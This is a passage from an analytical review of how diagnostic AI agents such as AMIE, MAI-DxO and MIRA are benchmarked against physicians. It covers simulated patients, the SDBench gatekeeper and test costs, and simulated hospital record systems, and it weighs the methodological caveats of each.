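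Warner and colleagues included AgentClinic among the 30 benchmarks in Medmarks, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ranked highest overall. The overall ranking combines many tasks, most of which involve no patient. Gemini 3 Pro came first on the tasks with automatically checkable answers but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, so a high overall rank does not reliably indicate how well a model would question a patient.

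### Members of the public

Bean and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones in a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

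The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Most did this for two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

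The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. Later they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants, running each scenario ten times with each model.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
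| Simulated users of those models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it read the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with people. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many participants left it out of their final answer. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were correct, so participants had to choose among them, and they chose poorly.

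In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the person never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others sent GPT-4o very similar messages about the same brain haemorrhage scenario, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

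Simulated users did better than people on both tasks and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

The researchers then checked whether simulated users at least struggled with the same scenarios as people. They plotted people's accuracy on each scenario against simulated users' accuracy and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated users was also ten points easier for people. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which amounts to no relationship.

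The level-of-care slopes make the simulation look somewhat worse than it was. Simulated users mostly scored 0% or 100% on a scenario, while people's scores are rarely that extreme. If people scored 60% on every scenario where simulated users scored 100%, and 30% on every scenario where simulated users scored 0%, the slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulation had separated the easy scenarios from the hard ones perfectly. This can't explain the slopes for naming conditions. Each slope is estimated from just ten scenarios, so all six are rough, but even the upper ends of their error ranges are well below 1.

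This study is only partly comparable to a diagnosis benchmark because the participants led the conversation and chose the final answer, whereas in AgentClinic the doctor agent does both. The more relevant result for a benchmark is that the models named a relevant condition at some point in the conversation 66% to 73% of the time, 18 to 32 points below their rate when given the full scenario.

The participants weren't ill. Someone with real pain in their side might be more likely to say where it hurts, or might be too frightened to type much. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask more follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models could do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that users would necessarily benefit.

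### Actors who consult by text

Google's AMIE studies used trained actors as patients. Medical schools and licensing bodies already test people this way in the objective structured clinical examination, where a candidate consults an actor and examiners score the consultation. Tu and colleagues adapted the exam to text chat and compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from Canada, the UK and India. An actor played each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physician then each submitted a ranked differential diagnosis, and three specialists graded both.

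AMIE's 12-point lead in top-1 accuracy comes from this study. The specialists also rated it higher on 30 of 32 quality measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. AMIE was trained on patients simulated by a language model, so it could have learned behaviours that work only on such patients. The result with human actors reduces that concern.

The physicians weren't used to consulting by text chat, and Tu and colleagues warn that their study doesn't represent normal practice. To test whether typing kept the physicians from asking enough questions, the researchers had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. AMIE did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and clearly better than the physicians. An automatic grader scored this comparison, though its results elsewhere in the study broadly matched the specialists'.

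The physicians had therefore collected enough information for a better diagnosis than they gave. The text format may still have held them back, because doctors normally use a patient's voice, complexion and movement to interpret an answer, whereas AMIE never had these cues. No physicians in the study saw the same actors in person or by video, so it can't measure how much the text format reduced their accuracy.

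The same limit applies to the later AMIE study, which tested disease management as well as diagnosis. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, each of which ran over three visits. In each scenario, the same actor played the patient at all three visits with both AMIE and the physician. Some scripted patients didn't share everything truthfully, which is rare when a model plays the patient. The physicians worked in India and Canada and had a median of nine years' experience after training. Both they and AMIE could search 627 clinical guidelines, but the guidelines were British, which may have put the physicians at a disadvantage. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), describes the set-up more fully.

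Panels of three specialists judged the overall plan appropriate in 95% of AMIE's first visits and 72% of the physicians'. The figures were 96% and 80% at the second visit, and 98% and 81% at the third. Physicians were slightly better at avoiding unnecessary tests in follow-up visits, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

AMIE's largest lead was in the precision of its treatment instructions, which the specialists found sufficient in 96% of first visits, compared with 62% for the physicians. The text format probably widened the gap. AMIE and the physicians both wrote their orders as free text, so a doctor in a hurry could name a drug and leave out the dose. Palepu and colleagues point out that hospital ordering systems often fill in a standard dose. They expect such a system to help AMIE, but it would presumably help a hurried doctor more, since AMIE already gave the dose.

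One of the paper's referees, a physician, read some of the scenarios and conversations. In the *Peer Review File*, the referee objected that one doctor jumped to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions, and said that colleagues who saw the transcript were also concerned. The doctor in the next scenario behaved much more as the referee expected. The referee had earlier called a case of phaeochromocytoma, a rare adrenal tumour, contrived because the disease seldom presents so obviously. A few examples can't show how common either problem was. If many physicians did treat the exercise casually, part of AMIE's lead would be due to their lack of effort.

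### Checking a simulated patient

The simplest check is to read transcripts alongside the case file and count the simulated patient's wrong answers, invented facts and clues offered before anyone asked. This will catch most leaks and inventions, but it will miss a patient who is accurate yet far too forthcoming, since the file doesn't record how much a real person would have left out.

Clinicians can also rate how realistic the patient seems. Three doctors read 20 AgentClinic dialogues and gave the patient an average of 6.7 out of 10. They complained that it was wordy and kept repeating the question. All three had co-written the study, so independent raters would be more convincing.

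Builders should also change who plays the patient and see whether the scores hold, which is why Schmidgall and colleagues recommend testing each doctor agent against several patient models. Tu and colleagues had trained actors in Canada and India perform the same 40 scenarios. AMIE's accuracy was about the same in both countries, and so was the physicians'.

A simulated patient can pass all these checks and still produce a misleading score. The most demanding check is to have the same agent interview simulated patients and real people about the same problems and compare the results case by case. If the benchmark reports a gap to physicians, the physicians also need to interview both groups.

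In an invented example, an agent diagnoses 80% of simulated patients correctly but only 65% of real ones, because real patients leave things out and the agent doesn't press them. Physicians, who have years of experience with vague patients, score 70% on simulated patients and 68% on real ones. The agent leads by 10 points on the benchmark but trails by three in the clinic, and no realism rating or transcript check would reveal this reversal.

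In Bean and colleagues' study, the simulated users failed a check of this kind. A model that only has to answer a doctor's questions has an easier task and might pass. The five-agent patient's developers compared it with a single-model patient in 650 simulated consultations, Specialist Language Courses reports. That comparison can show which simulation is more consistent, but testing whether either behaves like a real patient requires data from real patients.

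Apart from the agreement between Canada and India, the best evidence for using actors as patients is indirect. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE has since interviewed real patients before their appointments at a primary care clinic. The doctors there compared its transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and often found the summaries more detailed than standard intake notes. AMIE can evidently take a useful history from people who have no script, as the actor studies suggested. It is less clear whether its 12-point lead over physicians would hold in a clinic, where doctors can see and examine the patient.

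## Asking, testing and deciding when to stop

Doctors order tests to learn what a patient can't tell them, such as what will grow in a blood culture, but tests cost money, take time and sometimes hurt. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) to measure how well a test-taker decides what to ask, what to order and when to stop. The 65.5-point gap between agent and physicians comes from this benchmark. In October 2026, Microsoft published a revised study in *Science* in which some physicians could look things up, and the gap to those physicians was about 47 points.

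### How a case runs

The benchmark contains 304 consecutive CPC cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a hormone-producing tumour. The test-taker starts with a two- or three-sentence description of the patient. One describes a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood.

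At each turn in SDBench, the test-taker can ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case. It can't refer the patient to a specialist, try a treatment or schedule a follow-up appointment, all of which family doctors do every day. For many of these patients, a prompt referral would be the right decision, but SDBench has no way to credit it.

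The gatekeeper is o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that has the full journal article, including the diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules. It reveals only what a clinician could learn from the question asked or the test ordered, and it does not interpret results or give hints. The test-taker must order a scan to get a description of it, and must order the exact confirmatory test to get a finding that would settle the diagnosis.

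The gatekeeper also answers history questions in clinical language, as though the doctor were reading a medical record. Test-takers therefore avoid much of the difficulty of working with real patients, who may leave out details or describe them badly. A judge model then grades the final diagnosis.

### Why the gatekeeper invents results

In early trials, physicians and models often asked for information that the journal article didn't contain. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", which suggested that the test-taker was on the wrong track, because an article tends to report the tests that mattered to its authors.

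Suppose the man with the fevers were an SDBench patient. If a request for a sputum test came back "Not Available" but a request for a *Brucella* antibody test produced a number, the test-taker would learn, before reading the number, that the original doctors had thought brucellosis worth testing for. The "Not Available" reply would also discourage reasonable lines of investigation that those doctors had not followed.

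Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, and flagged eight as potentially problematic. After discussing the eight, the physicians decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

A published transcript shows how much the gatekeeper can make up. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Microsoft ran its agent on the case the day the journal published it, so the agent can't have memorised the article. The transcript labels nine of the 15 answers about her history as invented. One invented answer is her medication list, which includes desmopressin, a hormone drug. When the agent asked why she was taking it, the gatekeeper invented a confirmed diagnosis of central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that makes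 people pass large amounts of urine.

That disorder is a well-known feature of Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which immune cells build up in the tissues. After an invented blood result counted against its first choice, the agent ranked Erdheim-Chester first and named the biopsy pattern that would prove it. The gatekeeper then invented a biopsy result with that pattern, along with bone X-rays that supported the diagnosis.

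Each of these answers is plausible, and the woman's real symptoms did include thirst and heavy urination. But the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it makes up a result, so its results will probably agree with the diagnosis more reliably than real ones would. A real biopsy, for example, can miss the diseased tissue or be inconclusive. Agents and physicians use the same gatekeeper, but whoever requests more information has more chances to benefit.

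### What an investigation costs

SDBench charges $300 for a physician visit, which covers any number of questions in a row and ends when the test-taker orders a test. A language model translates each test order into US hospital billing codes, which the system looks up in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This produced a price for more than 98% of requests, and a language model estimated the rest.

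If tests carried no penalty, the best strategy would be to order all of them. Nori and colleagues use money as a rough stand-in for the other burdens of testing, including discomfort and delay, though a test's price doesn't always match how painful it is. They describe the totals as first-order approximations, which leave out things like the patient's travel and the time a physician spends writing a report. Because the same prices apply to every agent and physician, comparisons between them are more reliable than the dollar amounts.

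Even those comparisons can depend on how a test-taker phrases a request. In the transcript, the agent asked the woman whether she'd had any recent scans and what they found. The gatekeeper gave it the real findings of two CT scans and an MRI. Asking for old results is good practice, and under the benchmark's rules it costs nothing beyond the visit. A physician who ordered the same scans would have paid for all three. This may explain some of the difference in cost between test-takers, though one transcript isn't enough to tell how often it happened.

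### Choosing a useful test

A test is useful if its result could change the doctor's mind. Suppose the doctor initially gives the man with the fevers a one-in-three chance each of having spinal tuberculosis, lymphoma or brucellosis. A blood test for inflammation is reasonable for a man with fevers, but all three diseases usually cause inflammation, so the test would barely help her distinguish between them.

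Now suppose she asks about unpasteurised dairy, and that 80% of people with brucellosis would say yes, compared with 10% of people with either of the other diseases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the chance of brucellosis after a yes:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 80%

After a no, the probability would be 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9 + 0.9), or 10%. The question is free, and either answer changes the probability substantially.

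The doctor could then order an antibody test. If it is positive in 95% of people with brucellosis and 2% of people without it, a positive result raises the probability from 80% to 99.5%, and a negative result lowers it to 17%. After a positive result, an expensive scan could hardly change the diagnosis, so she can stop testing. She might still want the scan to plan treatment, but SDBench doesn't measure treatment planning. These percentages are invented, and real doctors rarely know them so precisely.

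### A panel of five doctors

Microsoft's agent, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO, or DxO), is meant to make a language model reason in roughly this way. It consists of prompts and software that can run on different companies' models. A single model plays five doctors, who debate the case before each action.

| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases with their probabilities, and updates it after each finding |
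| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate those diseases |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | Checks that test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

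The panel then agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues illustrate the difference this can make with a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 stuck to the hypothesis that an antibiotic had poisoned him. It ordered expensive tests, including a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431.

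DxO used the same model. In the first round, Dr. Hypothesis noted that the timing suggested a toxic exposure inside the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking some. A toxic alcohol test then found raised acetone, which the body makes from the isopropyl alcohol in some sanitisers, and DxO reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

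The case shows how one cheap question can replace several expensive tests if the answer is honest. A gatekeeper reports what is in the file, but a real patient who had secretly drunk sanitiser during alcohol withdrawal might well deny it, and the doctor would still need the toxicology test.

#### Five ways to run it

The researchers ran DxO in five versions. One diagnosed from the opening summary alone, and another could ask questions but not order tests. A budgeted version was given the estimated price of its tests and its spending so far, and could cancel an order. An unconstrained version had no budget. The ensemble version ran several unconstrained panels independently, and a further panel chose the best of their diagnoses. Its cost included the tests every panel ordered, adjusted for duplicates.

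The preprint, which first appeared in June 2025, reports these results.

| Test-taker | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, closed-book (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| DxO on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| DxO on o3, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Among the models working alone, the more accurate ones tended to spend more. Nori and colleagues suggest that weaker models spent less because they did not identify the right disease as a possibility, so they never ordered the test that would have found it.

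Extra spending improved accuracy less and less once the agent was already accurate. Removing the budget raised DxO's accuracy by two percentage points and its cost by $2,339 per case. For 100 patients, that is about $234,000 in additional tests for two more correct diagnoses, or $117,000 each. Two points is about six of the 304 cases, so chance could account for much of the gain in accuracy. Whether such a diagnosis is worth $117,000 depends on whether the disease is treatable, which SDBench doesn't record.

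### The 2025 comparison with physicians

For the preprint, the researchers recruited 21 physicians in the US and UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same gatekeeper the agents used. The researchers set no limit on time or tests but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, and didn't tell them whether their answers were right.

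The physicians completed about 36 cases each and gave 764 diagnoses in total. Cases took 11.8 minutes on average, so each physician spent around seven hours on the exercise. The best physician got 41% right, below GPT-4o's score.

After Microsoft AI announced the results in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) pointed out in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult, and argued that 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues had banned outside resources because the cases are available online and some search engines now show AI-written summaries that might suggest a diagnosis.

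The small number of physicians is probably less of a problem than the lack of specialists. A gap of more than 60 points is far too large to come from an unlucky sample of generalists, since the best of the 21 scored only 41%. But specialists normally see such patients, and how they would have scored can't be inferred from this sample.

#### Different cases

The main comparison also scored the agents on all 304 cases but the physicians on only the 56 most recent, held-back ones. The agents did better on those 56 than on the full set. DxO on o3, apparently in its unconstrained version, got 83.9% of them right, compared with 81.9% of all 304. Using the same 56 cases for everyone would therefore widen that version's lead over the physicians from 62 percentage points to 64.

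The good result on recent cases also counts against memorisation, since the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended.

#### Different amounts of questioning

The agents could send several requests at once, up to five questions or three tests per turn for DxO, whereas the physicians made theirs one at a time. When Nori and colleagues restricted DxO to single requests on the 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. Batching therefore doesn't explain why the agent did so well. Having to make single requests might still help explain why the physicians did badly, because people find it tedious to type each question and wait for the reply.

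The physicians asked much less, averaging 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. In the transcript of the woman with breathlessness, DxO asked 15 questions before ordering its first test, and many of those were several questions in one. Her case may not be typical, but there is little reason for a panel to stop early when it can ask five questions at a time.

A doctor with a sick patient would probably ask more than six or seven questions about a disease that other doctors had failed to diagnose. But physicians working through dozens of simulated cases have no patient to harm and have been asked to finish as many as possible, so they have good reason to guess and move on. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to get more cases right, though the relationship was noisy.

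Effort can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-4o spent slightly less per case than the physicians and was right more than twice as often. Its training data covered far more about rare diseases than any generalist has read, and that knowledge helps greatly with CPC cases. Nori and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of knowledge, and ask whether a hospital team would be a fairer comparison.

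### The 2026 study in *Science*

The revised study appeared on 22 October 2026 with new models, a second set of cases and physicians who could consult references. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the paper, gives these results for the journal cases.

| Test-taker | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, open-book | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
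| DxO on GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| DxO on GPT-5, with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Physicians without references got about 22% right, close to the preprint's figure, while those with references got 36%. If the two groups were otherwise similar, references appear to have added about 14 points. The open-book physicians could use the internet as well as books, according to *MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026). Some could have found the published case, which was the reason for the earlier ban, but their score suggests that few did.

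In 2025, Microsoft could say that its agent, DxO, was four times as accurate as physicians. The new ratio is a little over two, which Lapid (2026) reported as "more than twice as accurate" in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. DxO's accuracy had hardly changed, but the physicians did better because they could look things up, as doctors normally can.

#### Accuracy against cost

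The version of DxO that achieved the headline accuracy of 83.2% cost $705 more per case than the open-book physicians. The budgeted version cost less than half as much as the physicians and was still about 45 percentage points more accurate.

Average cost also doesn't reflect whether the diagnosis was correct. Dividing it by accuracy gives roughly $13,100 per correct diagnosis for the open-book physicians, compared with $6,500 for DxO and $2,800 for its budgeted version. This is somewhat unfair to the physicians, since a generalist's tests would still be useful to the specialist who saw the patient next.

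The open-book physicians also spent more than the closed-book physicians in the preprint, $4,725 against $2,963. Reading about a disease may have prompted them to test for it, but this is only a guess, because the two studies may not have priced everything the same way.

#### Emergency patients

The second set contains 325 emergency cases. DoNews reports that DxO got about 80% of them right and the physicians about 47%, a gap of 33 points. DxO scored three points lower than on the journal cases, and the physicians scored 11 points higher than the open-book group had. Emergency departments see many more ordinary illnesses than the *New England Journal* publishes, and generalists know those illnesses well.

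DxO did no better on the more ordinary cases, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that reference diagnoses drawn from hospital records are messier. *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes this set as de-identified hospital records closer in form to discharge summaries. As with other benchmarks built from such records, some reference diagnoses may be hard to reach from the information available.

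The emergency result is the better guide to everyday medicine, but that benchmark still includes only patients with a diagnosis. The preprint acknowledges that none of its journal patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure false alarms or show whether DxO's advantage would carry over to common conditions. It also says the results do not yet establish that DxO would help in real clinical decisions.

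A comparison with specialists is also still missing. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the physicians in the new study weren't specialists working together on difficult cases. A hospital team might close much of the remaining gap on the journal cases, since the doctors in each article eventually found the diagnosis. A team would also cost more than one generalist, and SDBench's price list doesn't include second opinions.

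Other researchers can now check some of this because Microsoft has released the benchmark's code and five made-up cases that anyone can use. The journal cases require a licence, and the hospital cases require training and a data agreement.

### What orchestration adds to the model

The lead that Microsoft's DxO has over physicians comes from both the underlying model's knowledge and the five-doctor panel. On the journal cases in *Science*, GPT-5 alone was already about 43 points ahead of the open-book physicians, and the panel added another 4.3 points. The model therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the measured gap.

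The panel had a larger effect on cost, which fell by almost $3,000 per case. In the preprint, DxO likewise cut o3's costs by 40% but raised its accuracy by only 3.3 points.

#### Weak models gained more

The preprint reports an average gain of 11 points across models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, with the weaker models gaining most. For o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models, the gain in accuracy from a single panel was small enough to be due to chance, but the savings were too large to be. The o3 ensemble clearly improved on a single run of o3, but combining the answers from several runs of o3 alone might have produced part of the same improvement.

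Nori and colleagues think the panel gives weaker models a structure they lack, such as an explicit list of candidate diseases. A stronger model may keep such a list without being prompted to. If so, the panel's effect on accuracy should shrink as models improve, unless they still make recurring errors that the panel can correct.

The *Science* paper describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. According to DoNews, GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. DxO linked the gums and teeth to the patient's past stomach surgery and lack of fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause and confirmed it with a vitamin C test. GPT-5 can certainly describe scurvy, but in this case it pursued an explanation that left out half the symptoms.

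Blanco reports that DxO's results held up or improved when Microsoft switched to GPT-5.5 without changing the panel. This shows that the software still works on a newer model, but GPT-5.5 alone may have improved by just as much. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, writes that, according to the study's own data, much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

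Working alone, o3 scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o, a far larger gain than the panel added to either o3 or GPT-5. But GPT-5 alone scored 78.9% in 2026, almost the same as o3's 78.6% in 2025, assuming the benchmark hadn't changed much. The panel helped less on the emergency cases, where Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the gains as limited.

#### What the comparison leaves open

The models working alone received a very short prompt to order tests and ask questions, and to make sure they asked for enough to reach a diagnosis. The prompt didn't mention price. DxO included a doctor role dedicated to saving money, so it is not surprising that it spent less. Adding one sentence that asked the models working alone to avoid unnecessary tests might have achieved some of the same savings, and would be a useful experiment.

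The preprint also can't show which of the five roles matters, because its versions of DxO all use the same basic panel, with questions, tests, budgets and ensembles turned on or off. After reading a selection of cases, the researchers credited Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the panel change course when o3 alone would have stuck to its first idea. To test this, they would need to remove one role at a time and run the cases again.

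#### Other agents

Work on other agents also suggests that the benefit of added structure depends on the model and the stage of the case. Sanghvi and colleagues' orchestration gave GPT-4o a ten-point gain, which fits the pattern of larger gains for older models. Their instruction to ask questions that would distinguish between the current candidate diagnoses resembles Dr. Test-Chooser's job, and it worked much better after a stretch of broader questions than near the start. A panel that debates three diseases in the first round could have the same problem if the right one isn't among them, which may be why DxO's long opening round of general questions is valuable.

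The orchestration that Google built around AMIE's original model lost most of its advantage on a newer model. A measured benefit from orchestration may therefore be out of date by the time a hospital considers buying the system.

General-purpose agent software hasn't given a clear advantage either. Manus and OpenManus, though newer, scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentClinic's image cases, but other parts of that test had changed too. A fair test would run the same model with and without the agent software, on the same cases and with the same instructions about cost.

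## Agents working in simulated hospital records

In SDBench, a test-taker types a request in ordinary English and a language model finds the answer in the case file. Hospital doctors have to find it themselves in an electronic health record, the software that stores each patient's notes, results and orders. If the man with the fevers had such a record, the laboratory would have filed his blood cultures under microbiology, and the only mention of his trip might be in a note from a clinic visit two months earlier. An agent would need the right software command to open each of these. To order the *Brucella* antibody test, it would have to pick that test from a long list, and the order would stay in the record for a grader to inspect.

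Agents working in simulated hospital records can fail in ways that have little to do with medical knowledge. An agent may suspect brucellosis but never open a relevant old note, or recommend the right antibiotics in its closing summary without prescribing them.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models in clinical decision-making* (Hager and colleagues, 2024) was an early test on hospital records. It gave open models, which anyone can download and run, cases of abdominal disease from MIMIC-IV. In a comparison on 80 cases, the models were less accurate than physicians, even though they received the patient's history at the start and didn't have to interview anyone. Those models are now several generations old. In 2026 the agent MIRA, which did have to conduct the interview, outscored physicians on cases from the same database.

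### How MIRA works

Ferber and colleagues describe MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent that works in a simulated hospital record system, in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026). MIRA runs on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. The simulated system follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that commercial record systems also use, so MIRA could in principle send the same commands to a real hospital's software.

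Reports of the study often mention that MIRA's eleven tools offer more than 85,000 options. According to the paper's supplement, 85,257 of these are procedures, including operations such as a pancreas transplant. MIRA finds procedures through a search that returns up to ten at a time. For diagnosis, it chooses among hundreds of tests: 246 blood values, 28 urine values, 176 microbiology tests, and 16 types of imaging for 19 parts of the body.

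A case starts with an interview in which a language model plays the patient, using the history the Boston doctors recorded and the patient's list of regular medicines. MIRA asks one or two questions at a time, then calls a planning tool that writes out the next steps, and follows them. The system returns the earliest recorded result for each test to reflect the patient's condition on arrival. MIRA finishes by naming a diagnosis and admitting the patient to hospital.

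In one example from the supplement, the patient has a cough, breathlessness and fever. MIRA requests a long list of blood values and receives most of them, including a raised white cell count. For albumin, C-reactive protein and D-dimer, the system returns "N/A" because the Boston doctors had not ordered those tests. MIRA then requests a chest CT scan. Because it works from text, it receives the radiologist's written report instead of the scan. The report describes dense consolidation in the left lung, the typical appearance of pneumonia, so the radiologist has already done much of the diagnostic work.

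### Results and the two groups of physicians

MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of the 574 emergency cases in the full set. According to The Decoder, its accuracy was 98.6% for appendicitis, which makes up about a quarter of the cases, but 77.6% for urinary tract infection and 72.4% for pneumonia.

Physicians attempted 311 of the cases, using the same simulated patient and tools through a graphical interface. The study has two groups of physicians, which press coverage has confused with each other. The first group had four residents (doctors still training in a specialty) and two subspecialists. The second had four board-certified physicians with seven to eleven years' experience, including in emergency departments. Within each group, one doctor handled each case.

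Kather's case counts show that the physicians' score of 78.1% belongs to the four board-certified physicians, although Nature Asia's press release attributes it to "six physicians". MIRA was right and the board-certified physician wrong in 48 cases, and the reverse was true in 18. MIRA's net lead was therefore 30 of 311 cases, which matches the difference between its score of 87.8% and the physicians' 78.1%. Its net lead over the group of six was 50 cases, or about 16 points, so the six scored about 71.7%. This is slightly above the 71.1% that The Decoder reports.

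The last two columns of this table compare MIRA with the board-certified physicians on the 311 shared cases.

| Disease | Cases in full set | Only MIRA correct | Only physician correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 148 | 5 | 0 |
| Cholecystitis (inflamed gallbladder) | 129 | 4 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism (clot in the lung) | 90 | 3 | 2 |
| Diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel) | 54 | 6 | 3 |
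| Pancreatitis (inflamed pancreas) | 52 | 8 | 1 |
| Urinary tract infection | 49 | 11 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 29 | 8 | 3 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 574 | 48 | 18 |

MIRA's overall lead over the physicians is too large to be explained by chance in which cases were selected, though there are too few cases of each disease to support firm conclusions about single diseases. Chance in which physicians were selected is harder to rule out. Each of the four board-certified physicians handled about 78 cases, so if one had scored 20 points below the other three, the group's average would have dropped by five points, about half of MIRA's lead.

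The comparison physicians worked in Germany, but the patients were American. EKFZ for Digital Health, the Dresden research centre where Kather works, says physicians in oncology and abdominal surgery at Heidelberg University Hospital did part of the clinical evaluation. Abdominal surgeons would know most of these diseases very well, but "evaluation" could mean either grading answers or attempting the cases.

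### Where the lead came from

MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values available in each patient's record, compared with 34.6% for the mixed group of physicians and 28.3% for the board-certified group. One of the paper's referees objected that an agent that gains accuracy only by ordering more tests is "just expensive". But the board-certified physicians got more diagnoses right than the mixed group with fewer blood tests, so more testing doesn't always improve accuracy.

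Missing scans can't explain the physicians' lower accuracy either. The board-certified physicians obtained more of the recorded imaging than MIRA in 46 cases, and MIRA obtained more in 22. The physicians also ordered more scans that weren't in the record, and got no results for those. Kather notes that the choice between ultrasound and CT often depends on local circumstances, and German doctors may have ordered scans that doctors in Boston would have skipped.

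The interface may explain part of MIRA's lead over physicians. Hospitals normally bundle common blood tests into panels that a doctor can order with one click. The researchers left these panels out, so physicians had to select each value from a list of about 250, which is tedious for a person but trivial for a language model. Two of MIRA's largest leads were on pancreatitis and urinary tract infection, which doctors usually confirm with a blood enzyme called lipase and with urine tests, respectively. A physician who forgot to select lipase could easily miss pancreatitis. The published tables don't show how often this happened, but they do show that physicians omitted the physical examination more often than MIRA did. In 36 cases, MIRA requested it and the board-certified physician didn't, while the reverse happened in only seven. Experienced doctors rarely forget this examination when they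 see a patient with abdominal pain in person, so the interface may have contributed to these omissions too.

The rules did favour the physicians in one respect. MIRA had to finish within 20 turns of conversation, and they had no limit.

#### Treatment orders

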